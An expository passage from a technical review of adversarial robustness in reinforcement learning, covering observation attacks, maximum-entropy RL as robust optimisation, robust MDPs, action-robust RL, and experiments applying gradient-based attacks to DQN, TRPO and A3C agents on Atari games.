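The two theorems cover only policies without memory. An agent that counts its steps can stay for nine steps, move once and repeat. Like the policy that stays with probability 0.9, it ignores its observations, and from the worst start it also gets about 60.7. Staying with probability 0.9 helps because the agent occasionally moves, and counting steps achieves this just as well as choosing at random.

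An agent that also sees its rewards, which the adversary in this model does not falsify, can do much better. It can stay on the first step, then move after any step that gave no reward and stay after any other. Starting from state 2 or 3, it collects the full 100. Starting from state 1, it misses only the first point, for a return of 99. This policy is deterministic, and the adversary cannot affect it because it depends only on the rewards.

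In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues examine memory in a small grid world with one goal and several traps. The adversary can shift the agent's observed position by one square. Without an attack, the best policy goes straight to the goal. Under the worst attack, the same policy repeatedly steps into a trap. The agent stored its policy in a table instead of a neural network, so the weakness lay in the policy itself rather than in a network's errors in processing its input.

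They then fixed this adversary and looked for the agent's best policy against it. Each true state now produces observations with fixed probabilities, so the agent faces an ordinary POMDP, where memory usually helps. A standard solver found a policy with eight memory states that got close to the maximum reward. A new adversary trained against this policy might still find a weakness in it.

### Total variation distance

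Most policies react to what they see, so an attack can usually change their actions. Zhang and colleagues limit the harm by how much those actions can change. They measure the change by the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For a finite set of actions, it is

D(π, π′) = ½ Σₐ |π(a) − π′(a)|

It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no action in common. Write D_max for the largest distance between the agent's action probabilities at a true state s and at any state in B(s). The theorem is that from every starting state

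V(s) without attack − V(s) under the worst attack ≤ α D_max

where α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max and R_max is the size of the largest reward.

The proof treats an agent that follows π but sees a falsified state ŝ instead of the true state s as an agent that sees s and follows a different policy, π′(a | s) = π(a | ŝ), because the two behave identically. It can then use an earlier result by Achiam and colleagues on how far the returns of two similar policies can differ in the same MDP. The 1 in the brackets accounts for the difference in immediate reward. The larger term accounts for later differences, since different actions lead to different states, where the agent may earn less.

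For the greedy rule, the distance can jump from 0 to 1. In the earlier state with three actions and Q = (1.0, 0.9, 0.2), an attack that lowers the first estimate by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1 swaps the top two. The greedy agent then switches from always taking action 1 to always taking action 2, a distance of 1. Under softmax, the two actions swap their probabilities. At temperature 0.1 these are 0.731 and 0.269, so the distance is 0.46. At temperature 1 they are 0.425 and 0.384, so the distance is 0.04.

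The same disturbance doesn't change the agent's choice in a state where the best action has a larger lead. If Q = (1.0, 0.5, 0.2), the estimates become (0.9, 0.6, 0.2), and action 1 still has the highest value.

| Action rule | Distance when the top two are close | Distance when the top action is well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

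With the wider gap, the greedy agent is the only one of the three whose behaviour doesn't change. An agent can therefore keep the distance small either by spreading probability over several actions or by having a best action with a clear lead. Value-based and policy-based agents can both do either, and Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to justify a training penalty for DQN, DDPG and PPO.

Continuous actions need a different treatment, because if an agent such as DDPG outputs a single number, any change in that number, however tiny, gives a distance of 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider a noisy version of the policy, which draws the action from a bell curve with spread σ around the agent's output. If an attack shifts the output by a small amount d, the distance is roughly 0.4 d/σ. (They give 0.8 because they leave out the factor of one half in the definition there.) With a spread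 of 0.1 and a shift of 0.02, the distance is about 0.08. Doubling the spread halves the distance, but it also makes the agent's actions less precise when nobody is attacking it.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, and usually a very loose one. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, but no agent can lose more than 100, so the limit is informative only if D_max is below about 0.005. Even the distance of 0.04 for softmax at temperature 1 gives a limit of nearly 800. At γ = 0.9, α falls to 182 and the largest possible loss to 10, so the limit is informative at distances below 0.055.

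A large distance does not imply a large loss either. If two actions are equally good, an attack that makes the agent switch from one to the other gives a distance of 1 but causes no loss.

The theorem also compares a policy's reward under attack only with the same policy's reward without an attack. In the three-state example, "always stay" has a distance of 0 and loses nothing under attack, but it earns nothing from state 1 even without an attack. So the theorem cannot establish that a stochastic policy is better than a deterministic one. It explains why smoother action probabilities might help, but experiments have to show whether they do.

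### When the best action stays the same

In the three-state example, the adversary can make any state look like any other, but real attacks on game screens change each pixel very slightly. A person looking at the altered screen would usually still see the ball in the same place and make the same move. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) base their reply on this in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*. They assume that every state the adversary may show has the same best action or actions as the true state, which they call the consistency assumption of policy.

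If the assumption holds, the best deterministic policy for the ordinary MDP is also the best policy under attack. The core of the argument is short:

1. The agent sees ŝ and takes an action that is best in ŝ.
2. By assumption, that action is also best in the true state s, so the agent still gets the full value V\*(s) from every start.
3. No other policy can do better under attack, because an attacked policy behaves like some policy in the ordinary MDP, and none of those gets more than V\*(s).

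In a longer proof, Li and colleagues change the Bellman equation to include the adversary and show that Q\* still solves it. Contrary to what the three-state example suggests, they conclude that an optimal policy against the worst adversary exists, needs no randomness, and loses no reward by being robust when there is no attack.

The three-state example is consistent with this result because it violates the assumption in every state. The best action is to move in state 1 and to stay in states 2 and 3, but the adversary can show state 1 as either of the others, and either of them as state 1. If the adversary could only swap states 2 and 3, the assumption would hold and the ordinary best policy would keep its 100. In the grid world with traps, the assumption also fails wherever two neighbouring squares need different moves.

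The more often the assumption fails, the weaker the result. Li and colleagues consider a continuous state space in which the adversary can shift the observation by at most a distance δ. They prove that the assumption can fail only within δ of states where two actions tie for best or where Q\* jumps. They expect such states to be very rare in complex tasks, so they estimate the share of states where the assumption fails at around δⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions of the state. That share would be practically zero for a game screen with thousands of pixels.

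The proof of this estimate covers only the case where ties occur at finitely many states. That case is unusual, because regions with different best actions generally meet along a boundary, and the assumption fails in a band on both sides of it. Suppose the state is a position in a square of side 1, and the best action is "right" in the left half and "left" in the right half. The ties then form a line down the middle, and the assumption fails in a band of width 2δ around it. At δ = 0.01, this band covers 2% of the square, while δ² would be 0.01%.

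Taken literally, the assumption is even stronger, because it must hold in every state. If you can get from any state to any other in steps no longer than δ, the best action cannot change at any step, so it must be the same everywhere. In a task where the best action varies, the assumption can be exactly true only if there are gaps wider than δ between some states, as there may be between the screens a video game can really produce. For a robot whose position varies continuously, it can be true only approximately.

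*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assumption with a restriction on the adversary. In its "intrinsic" state-adversarial MDP, the adversary may show only states in B(s) that have the same best actions as s. The theorem then holds by definition, but it gives no protection against an attacker who ignores the restriction. The paper argues that restricted and unrestricted adversaries hardly differ in complex environments, based on the same estimate of how rare the exceptions are.

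An agent may also spend a large share of its time in a small share of the state space. For example, an agent that balances a pole by pushing left or right tries to keep the pole upright, and the better push switches between left and right near the upright position.

Mistakes near such a boundary may be cheap, though, and this supports the deterministic policy even where the assumption fails. Suppose that the optimal action values Q\* never differ by more than c between the true state and the one the adversary shows. An action that is best in the shown state is then at most 2c worse than the best action in the true state. If the agent makes such a mistake at every step, its total loss is at most

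2c + 2cγ + 2cγ² + … = 2c/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.001, the loss is no more than 0.2, even if the greedy policy switches abruptly and has a total variation distance of 1. In the three-state example, c is 1, so the formula allows a loss of up to 200, and the actual loss is 100. In this argument, the agent is protected because similar-looking states have similar action values, and it doesn't need to randomise.

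### Why trained agents are still easy to fool

These results concern the exact optimal values, but a trained network only approximates them. Li and colleagues show that an approximation can be very good on average and still leave the agent open to attack almost everywhere.

Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and a network's values are right except in narrow strips, where a bad action has the highest value. Each strip is 0.0001 wide, and a new one begins every 0.01. The strips make up 1% of the state space, so the average error can be small, and an agent that nobody attacks rarely lands in one. But an adversary who can shift the observation by 0.01 can always reach a strip. Sampling actions from the same values with softmax would not solve this if the bad action's value is far above the others, because the agent would still take that action nearly every time.

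Li and colleagues prove that training should keep the largest error over all states and actions small, rather than the average error. In their example, if the largest error is small enough, the adversary can succeed only near the boundary where the best action really changes. Ordinary Q-learning reduces an average error, which they see as a reason DQN agents that play well are so easy to mislead. The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues extends the argument to policy-based methods. It treats the training objectives of REINFORCE and PPO as averages too and finds the same weakness. On this account, an agent's vulnerability comes from how training measures error, whether the agent learns values or a policy.

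A learning algorithm may not find the best policy under attack, even if that policy is also the best one without an attack. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary policy-gradient training with a version that trains against attacks. Both tend to settle at policies that following the gradient can't improve further. Ordinary training usually ended at policies with high returns that were easy to attack, while training against attacks tended to produce more robust policies with lower returns.

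## Proofs and examples about changed rewards, dynamics and actions

Even if an agent sees its surroundings correctly, the rewards, the dynamics or the effects of its actions may have changed since training. Usually no attacker causes these changes, but most of the proofs assume an adversary who knows the agent's action probabilities and picks the worst change from a permitted set, because a policy will perform at least as well under any other change in the set. Whether a random policy gives the best guarantee depends on what the set contains.

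### The maximum-entropy objective

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives the agent an entropy bonus on top of its ordinary reward. At each step the agent receives

r(s, a) + α H(π(· | s)), where H(p) = −Σₐ p(a) ln p(a)

and training maximises the expected sum over the episode. The entropy H measures how spread out the probabilities are. With two actions, it is 0 for a deterministic policy and 0.693 for a fair coin. The coefficient α sets how much reward the agent will give up for a more even spread.

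For a single decision, the best policy under this objective is the softmax rule with temperature α. Over many steps, the bonus also includes the entropy of later decisions, so the agent comes to prefer states in which several actions are about equally good. SAC trains with this objective. A3C and PPO usually add only the entropy of the current decision to their updates, so the results below do not strictly apply to them.

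### The bonus as a worst case over rewards

The link to robustness comes from an identity about entropy:

H(p) = min over u of [ ln Σₐ exp(u(a)) − Σₐ p(a) u(a) ]

Here u is any list of numbers, one per action. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives exp(u(a)) / Σ exp(u) = p(a), so the minimum is at u(a) = ln p(a), plus any constant. When the constant is zero, the first term is ln 1 = 0 and the second is the entropy.

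Adding a constant to u leaves the bracket unchanged, so you can always choose u to make the first term zero. The objective for one decision then becomes

Σₐ p(a) r(a) + α H(p) = min over u of Σₐ p(a) [ r(a) − α u(a) ], with Σₐ exp(u(a)) = 1

The left side is the reward plus the entropy bonus, and the right side is the ordinary expected reward after an adversary replaces r(a) with r(a) − αu(a). An agent that maximises the left side therefore maximises its expected reward against the worst replacement.

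The exponentials add up to 1, so no u(a) can be above zero, and the adversary can only raise rewards. The most it can do is give the larger increases to actions the agent rarely takes.

Suppose that action 1 gives a reward of 1, action 2 gives a reward of 0 and α is 1. The best policy takes action 1 with probability 0.731 and action 2 with probability 0.269. The adversary responds to this policy by adding 0.313 to the reward for action 1 and 1.313 to the reward for action 2, so both give 1.313. If the agent always takes action 1, the adversary can make the bonus on that action as small as it likes by putting a large enough bonus on action 2, so the agent is guaranteed a reward of only 1.

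The guarantee of 1.313 exceeds 1, the most the agent could earn in the original game, because the set of rewards the adversary may choose from does not contain the original rewards. If the adversary adds the same bonus to every reward, that bonus must be at least 0.693. Subtracting 0.693 from every reward in the set brings the original rewards into it and does not change the ranking of policies.

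| Probability of action 1 | Reward if nothing changes | Guarantee with bonuses | Guarantee after subtracting 0.693 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.307 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.225 | 0.532 |
| 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.313 | 0.620 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.193 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |

In the last column, the adversary can lower one action's reward only by raising the other's by more. For example, to lower action 1's reward by 0.5, it has to raise action 2's by at least 1.05. The softmax policy receives part of that increase, unlike the deterministic policy. In exchange for this protection, the softmax policy earns 0.731 instead of 1 when the rewards don't change.

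Eysenbach and Levine proved in their 2019 paper that the same equality holds over whole episodes when the adversary chooses its bonuses separately in each state. They tested it on ten one-step problems with five actions each, where the agent saw only a noisy reward for the action it took. Maximum-entropy learning converged to the best possible worst-case reward. Fictitious play, a standard method for two-player games that repeatedly responds to the opponent's average past behaviour, failed unless it was also given the rewards of actions it had not taken.

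### The guarantee covers a particular set of rewards

The equality is exact, but the user cannot choose the set. If every reward falls by 1, or if the two actions in the example swap rewards, the new rewards lie outside the set even after the subtraction. After a swap, the softmax policy would earn more than "always action 1" (0.269 instead of 0), but the theorem does not guarantee this.

Raising α also does not simply increase protection. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, note with some surprise that raising α shrinks the set of rewards around a fixed training reward. In the example, the smallest equal bonuses the adversary can give grow from 0.693 at α = 1 to 1.386 at α = 2. If you subtract those equal bonuses, however, the adversary can lower a single action's reward by more as α grows, and by as much as 1.386 at α = 2.

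Their appendix also shows that, for any collection of reward functions, there is a training reward that makes maximum-entropy learning produce the best worst-case policy. This training reward is the logarithm of that policy's own probabilities, so computing it requires already knowing the policy. Eysenbach and Levine instead search for a training reward whose protected set contains all the rewards in the collection. On ten one-step problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions, this method reached 91% of the best achievable worst-case reward, while choosing uniformly at random reached 60%. Training on each action's lowest possible reward, a seemingly cautious approach, reached 56%.

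### Changed dynamics

For changes in the dynamics, the 2021 paper offers a lower bound in place of an equality. It applies when all rewards are positive and an episode has T steps. The agent has to train on a different, more pessimistic reward,

r̄ = (1/T) ln r(s, a) + the entropy of the next state

The logarithm penalises uneven rewards. An agent that earns 1 or 100 with equal chance averages 50.5, but the exponential of its average logarithm is only 10. The second term favours actions with uncertain outcomes. You can ignore it if the noise is the same everywhere, but otherwise you need a good model of the environment to compute it.

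The proof turns a change of dynamics into a change of reward:

1. Write the probability of each episode in the changed environment as its probability in training multiplied by a ratio for every step.
2. Take the logarithm of the expected return and move it inside the average, which can only lower the result. The product of ratios becomes a sum, with one term per step.
3. Treat each term as a reward that the adversary has altered, and apply the entropy identity.

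The adversary has a budget ε for how far the new dynamics may depart from the old, averaged over the states the agent visits. It can spend the budget on large changes in a few states or small changes in many. With J for the maximum-entropy objective under the pessimistic reward, the argument supports

worst-case return ≥ T exp(J − ε)

The printed theorem omits ε, but a small example shows that the term is necessary. Suppose an environment runs for ten steps and has one state and two actions, each of which gives a reward of 1. The total reward is always 10. For an agent that chooses between the actions with a fair coin, J is 10 × 0.693 = 6.93, and the printed formula would guarantee a total reward of 10,240. The smallest budget ε that permits any dynamics here is also 6.93. Subtracting it from J gives the correct guarantee of 10.

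An agent that always takes the same action also earns 10, but its J is 0 and its corrected guarantee is about 0.01. The bound can therefore be extremely loose for a deterministic policy, so a low guarantee does not imply a low return.

The permitted changes are also unusual. In a worked example, the agent's next position is drawn from a bell curve centred on a point that depends on its action. The adversary may shift the centre only if it also widens the curve. A shift that leaves the amount of noise unchanged, such as a steady side wind, would require an infinite budget. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set of permitted changes differs from the sets engineers normally use in robust control, and that maximum-entropy learning may not be robust to changes in those sets.

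### What happened when the environment changed

The experiments in the 2021 paper test changes that are more ordinary than those the theorem covers. In one, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal on an empty table. Eysenbach and Levine then tested it with three blocks, each 3 cm wide, across the usual route. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes and often got round the blocks. The agent with ordinary training always took the same route and almost always hit them. According to the appendix, both agents ran the same SAC code, with α at 0.01 for the maximum-entropy agent and 0.00001 for the other, though the main text calls the second agent TD3. If the appendix is right, the agents differed only in the size of the bonus. But the bonus changes what the agent learns as well as how randomly it acts, so the experiment cannot separate these two effects.

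A navigation task comes closer to separating the effect of random actions from that of maximum-entropy training. The agent had to cross a plane past high-penalty areas, and the test added an L-shaped wall. The ordinary agent always ran into the wall. When Eysenbach and Levine added random noise to its actions without retraining it, it could get around the wall, but it also strayed into the penalty areas. The maximum-entropy agent acted almost deterministically near the penalty areas and more randomly where there was room, and it often avoided both the wall and the penalties. Randomness helped in this task even without retraining, but the agent incurred much less penalty when it had learned where to act randomly.

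Two further tests varied the size of the disturbance. In the pushing task, the experimenters knocked the puck in a random direction after 20 steps, and only the agent with the largest α coped when the knock was hard. In the other test, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the worst hole position for each agent. Both agents succeeded nearly every time when the hole had moved only slightly. When it had moved 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded, and neither agent succeeded at larger distances.

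The test of changed rewards is weaker evidence because SAC was tested on almost the same quantity it had trained on. On four simulated control tasks, SAC got a high return under the worst reward in the permitted set, while an agent without the entropy bonus did not. That worst reward is r(s, a) − ln π(a | s), and its average is the maximum-entropy objective with α = 1. SAC had trained on that objective with α = 0.2.

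### Robust Markov decision processes

In a robust MDP, the user chooses the set of changes. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use a record of what happened in the environment to build a region that contains the true transition probabilities with, say, 95% confidence. They then look for the policy with the best worst-case return over that region. With the same confidence, the policy's true return will be at least that worst-case return.

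Researchers call the imaginary opponent who picks the probabilities "nature". Whether the agent should randomise depends on how freely nature can choose. Write W(a, x) for the value of action a when nature has chosen x. For any action probabilities π,

min over x of Σₐ π(a) W(a, x) ≥ Σₐ π(a) min over x of W(a, x)

A set is called (s, a)-rectangular if nature can make a separate choice for each state and action. Nature then makes every action as bad as possible, and the two sides are equal. The right side is an average of fixed numbers, so a deterministic policy is enough, as in an ordinary MDP.

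In an s-rectangular set, nature makes one choice per state, and that choice affects all the actions there. The left side can then be larger, because the worst choice for one action may be good for another. For example, suppose action 1 gives a reward of x and action 2 gives 1 − x, and nature sets x between 0 and 1. Nature sets x to 0 if the agent always takes action 1 and to 1 if it always takes action 2, so the agent gets 0 either way. An agent that chooses by flipping a fair coin gets 0.5 on average, whatever x is. If nature could set the two rewards separately, it would set both to 0, and the agent that flips a coin would also get 0.

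The advantage shrinks as the uncertainty does.

| Range of x | Action 1 guarantees | Action 2 guarantees | Fair coin guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, action 1 is better for every possible x, so choosing by coin flip does worse. Randomising is a hedge that helps only when the agent cannot tell which action is better.

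As with hidden states, memory can often replace the coin. Suppose that x stays the same for the whole task and that γ = 0.9. A deterministic agent can try action 1 once, learn x from the reward, and take the better action from then on. Its worst case is x = 0.5, where it earns 5 in total. Flipping the coin earns 5 on average for every x, while the deterministic agent earns 9 if x is 0 and 10 if x is 1.

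*Partial Policy Iteration for Robust MDPs* describes s-rectangular sets as often less conservative and therefore more suitable in practice, but harder to compute with because the best policy may be random. For example, the same wind can make it harder for a robot to pass a pillar on the left and easier to pass it on the right. A model in which the wind can blow against the robot on both sides would be too pessimistic, and it would not show why randomising can help.

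A deterministic policy can still be optimal when uncertainties share a cause, though. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) proves this for a model in which common factors link the uncertainty in different states. By the inequality above, a mixture can beat the best single action only if the worst case differs between actions. For example, if a slippery floor is the worst case for every action, the agent gains nothing by mixing them.

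### Random steps near a cliff

The disturbance can come from the agent's own random actions. In Sutton and Barto's cliff walk, Q-learning learned the short route along the edge and sometimes fell when it took a random step, while Sarsa learned a longer, safer route. Some arithmetic on their grid, four squares high and twelve wide, shows how much the random steps reduce the agent's reward.

The route along the edge takes 13 steps, for a return of −13 if the agent never slips. It passes ten squares directly above the cliff. With ε = 0.1 and four directions to choose from, the agent steps down by accident with probability 0.025 on each square, so it falls on about 22% of its attempts to cross. Each fall subtracts 100 points from the return and sends the agent back to the start. The agent falls 0.29 times on average before it gets across, so the falls alone lower its average return by about 29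 points.

One row further up, the route takes 15 steps, and an agent falls only if it makes two accidental downward steps almost in succession. The agent loses 2 more points by taking the longer route but avoids nearly all of the 29-point loss. This route is better when ε is above roughly 0.008. Below that, the edge is better even for an agent that allows for its own mistakes.

Sarsa's values account for the agent's random steps, unlike Q-learning's. If a slippery floor caused the same missteps, they would be part of the environment's dynamics, and Q-learning would also learn to stay away from the edge. In both cases, the best response is a deterministic plan that stays far enough from the edge to allow for random steps, because more randomness would only cause more falls.

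### When an adversary disturbs the action

The steps that send the agent over the cliff are random. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, study what changes if an adversary chooses those steps. The effect depends on how the adversary interferes.

In one of their two models, the adversary takes over completely with probability β and otherwise leaves the agent alone, much as someone might occasionally shove a robot. The value of a state is then

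(1 − β) Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a) + β min over b of Q(s, b)

where Q allows for future interference. The agent's probabilities appear only in the first term, which is an average, so taking the top action is best. The adversary's worst shove is the same whatever the agent intended, and a mixture has nothing to hedge against. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives another proof that a deterministic policy suffices, for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

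In the other model, the adversary alters every action. If the agent chooses a and the adversary chooses b, the action carried out is (1 − β)a + βb. This resembles a constant force, such as extra weight. Tessler and colleagues prove that the best policy in this model may have to be random. Their example has one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the combined action, so the reward is highest at −1 and 1 and zero at 0.

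If an agent always chooses 1, the adversary always chooses −1, and the agent earns (1 − 2β)² as long as β is at most one half. If the agent instead chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, it earns (1 − β)² + β²b² on average, where b is the adversary's action. The adversary can't oppose the agent's action without knowing which one it will be, so its best choice is b = 0.

| Adversary's share β | Best fixed action | Fair coin between −1 and 1 |
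|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The advantage of a random choice disappears if the adversary sees the drawn action before it pushes. It also depends on the shape of the reward. In this example the two good actions lie at opposite ends with a bad one between them, as when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side but not go through it. If the reward instead has a single rounded peak, such as 1 − a², as when a robot has to hold one exact position, the average of several actions always does at least as well as a random choice among them, whatever the adversary adds.

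Tessler and colleagues then trained agents for simulated walking and balancing tasks. They used a version of DDPG in which a second network learns to disturb the first, and both networks are deterministic. Their own theorem implies that deterministic networks may miss the best policy for the added push. In most tasks, both kinds of training still beat ordinary DDPG, whether or not random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, training with occasional takeovers also helped when the robot's mass differed from training. At balancing a pole, training with takeovers did worse than ordinary DDPG, perhaps because the second network was too strong for the agent to learn the task. The successes show that an agent can become more robust to changed dynamics without acting randomly.

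Eysenbach and Levine ran SAC on the same tasks with changed masses, using five training runs and 30 test episodes for each. SAC with a large α did at least as well as both of these older methods and needed no second network. Larger networks made little difference to the older methods overall, but on Hopper they helped the version with occasional takeovers outperform SAC when the robot was much heavier. Eysenbach and Levine present maximum-entropy learning as a simple robust method and do not claim that it is the best.

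## Experiments that attack different algorithms with the same method

The claim that value-based agents are easier to attack goes back to *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), where tiny changes to the screens of Atari games did more harm to DQN than to TRPO or A3C. Later experiments only partly support the claim, and the agents in all of them differed in more than how they chose their actions.

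### The fast gradient sign method

Most of the experiments use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which researchers first used to fool image classifiers. The attacker needs a loss J, a number that goes up as the network's answer gets worse. In training, an algorithm changes the network's weights to lower J. In an attack, the weights stay the same and the attacker changes the input x to raise J:

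x′ = x + ε sign(∇J)

The gradient ∇J gives the effect on J of a small increase in each input value, such as the brightness of a pixel. The attacker raises a value by ε if that increases J and lowers it by ε otherwise. (Here ε is the size of the change, not the exploration rate of the epsilon-greedy rule.)

Each pixel changes very little, but the effects add up. An Atari agent typically sees the last four frames of the game at 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose one output of the network is a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker shifts each number by 0.001 in the direction of its weight, the output changes by 0.28. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel, and the output would typically change by only 0.0017. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Huang and colleagues point out that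 they often behave like weighted sums over large regions, so a single gradient is often enough to compute the attack.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, found the same contrast between random noise and FGSM with an A3C agent playing Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent's score, while noise of up to 0.05 seriously reduced it. FGSM defeated the agent with changes of 0.001 and 0.005. The agent's policy was stochastic, so randomness alone did not protect it.

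To attack an agent, you also have to decide what counts as a worse answer. Huang and colleagues assumed that a trained agent's preferred action a\* is the right one and used

J = −ln π(a\* | x)

which rises as the agent becomes less likely to take that action. The attacker doesn't have to work out which action is really best. But this loss also ignores how bad the other actions are, so the attacker may spend the whole budget on making the agent switch to an action that is nearly as good.

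Besides capping the change to each pixel, Huang and colleagues tried two other limits on the attacker. One caps the overall length of the change, and the other caps the sum of all the changes, which lets the attacker alter a few pixels a lot. At ε = 0.001, the sum is limited to about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In Pong, the attacker did best under this limit by drawing a fake ball below the real one.

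### The zero gradient of a greedy agent

FGSM fails against a greedy agent unless the attacker modifies the method. A very small change to a pixel almost never changes which action ranks highest, so that action keeps its probability of 1. The loss J then stays the same and its gradient is zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

An attack that relied on the gradient of the greedy rule would make DQN look immune, even though a slightly larger change in the right direction may switch its action completely. The gradient doesn't show which direction that is. Huang and colleagues therefore computed the attack using a softmax of the Q-values at temperature 1 in place of the greedy rule. When the agent played, it still took the action with the highest value.

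With the softmax, the gradient becomes

∇J = Σₐ π(a | x) ∇Q(x, a) − ∇Q(x, a\*)

so the attacker lowers the value of the top action and raises the others in proportion to their softmax probabilities. Take the earlier state with Q = (1.0, 0.9, 0.2). At temperature 1, about two-thirds of the upward push goes to action 2 and one-third to action 3. At temperature 0.1, nearly all of it goes to action 2, which is almost as good as action 1. The attacker's choice of temperature can therefore affect how much harm the attack does, even though the agent never uses a temperature when it plays.

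The softmax makes FGSM usable against DQN, but the attack still differs from the one on A3C. When A3C samples its actions, the attacker lowers a probability that the agent uses to choose an action. DQN doesn't choose actions with the softmax probabilities, so lowering one is only an indirect way to try to change its top action.

### DQN, TRPO and A3C on four Atari games

Huang and colleagues trained all three algorithms on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept at most three whose scores came close to the best. Each result is an average over ten playthroughs.

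All three algorithms were vulnerable. In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. Neighbouring shades in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so rounding the altered picture to 8 bits would restore the original. An attacker making a change this small therefore has to alter the numbers on their way into the network.

DQN was more vulnerable than the other two algorithms, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders when the attacker could change each pixel only up to a set maximum. Huang and colleagues call this an interesting observation but do not explain it.

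An important strength of the comparison is that all three algorithms used the same network design, so a difference in architecture cannot explain the result. The comparison also has several weaknesses. Only one A3C policy for Seaquest was good enough to keep, so on one of the three games where DQN stood out, the comparison with A3C depends on a single trained network. The three implementations came from different sources. TRPO and A3C each trained for 200 million steps, while Huang and colleagues say only that DQN trained for two days. They also do not state whether the TRPO and A3C agents sampled their actions in the tests or took the most likely one.

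A second set of tests suggests that the algorithms share many weaknesses. Huang and colleagues computed changes to the image that would fool one agent, then showed the changed images to another. The attack worked less well than when the attacker knew the target's own network, and worse still when the two agents had learned by different algorithms. But it still lowered scores considerably in most games, especially with larger changes. When the attacker could alter a few pixels a lot, an attack computed on a different algorithm was nearly as effective as one computed on the target itself, presumably because those pixels can form a fake ball that misleads any agent that has learned to follow the ball.

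Behzadan and Munir's (2018) review, *The Faults in Our π\*s*, restates the finding that DQN is more vulnerable than TRPO and A3C, and notes that those two train stochastic policies while DQN's policy is deterministic. Randomness is therefore an obvious possible cause, but the original experiment did not test it.

### A different result on Pong

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) compared DQN with A3C on five Atari games, three of which were also used in the other experiment. Their attacker tried to make the agent take its least preferred action, rather than only making the preferred action less likely. They used a slower method by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen output.

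Their attacker also chose when to strike. In Pong, it hardly matters what the agent does while the ball is far away, but a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses the point. To find such moments, Lin and colleagues computed

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

and attacked only when c was above a threshold. For DQN, they again used a softmax of the Q-values at temperature 1. Attacking a quarter of the steps in this way did as much damage on average as attacking all of them.

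Lin and colleagues found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most of the games, but not on Pong. Huang and colleagues had named Pong as one of the games where DQN was particularly weak, so the two results conflict. The conflict could come from the different attacks or from Lin and colleagues' use of a different network for each algorithm. In their review, Behzadan and Munir report that Lin and colleagues found DQN more vulnerable, but they don't mention the exception.

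Lin and colleagues suggest that A3C resisted attack better because it is the stronger player. It generally scores higher than DQN on Atari games, and earlier work on image recognition had found that more accurate networks were harder to fool. The explanation might also fit the exception, Pong, because both algorithms can play it very well and A3C may have had no advantage there. But Lin and colleagues offer the explanation only for the overall pattern, and it does not account for DQN's weakness on Pong in the other experiment.

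They also tried to lure agents into a chosen target situation. A second network predicted future frames, a planning program looked for actions that would lead to the target, and the attacker then falsified each frame so that the agent would take the next planned action. In three of the five games, this succeeded more than 70% of the time for targets less than 40 steps away. The attack worked against both DQN and A3C.

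Kos and Song found that a policy-based agent's value estimates can help an attacker choose when to attack. An A3C agent doesn't use these estimates to choose actions, but they are part of its network, so a white-box attacker can read them. Kos and Song altered frames only when the estimated value was high, which meant that the agent was close to scoring. This was much more effective than altering every tenth frame, although the two methods altered similar numbers of frames per game (about 120 and 125, respectively).

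### DQN's loss function and small differences in value

DQN's vulnerability may come from its loss function rather than from the greedy rule. DQN learns by reducing the square of the Bellman error, which is the bracket in the Q-learning update. This square is small when the value estimates are accurate. The loss doesn't reward the network for keeping the values of different actions far apart, and the correct values are often very close together. Suppose an agent is 20 steps from a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and a wrong move merely wastes one step. The right move is then worth 0.818 and the wrong one 0.810, so a network that has learned these values perfectly has a gap of only 0.008 between its two outputs.

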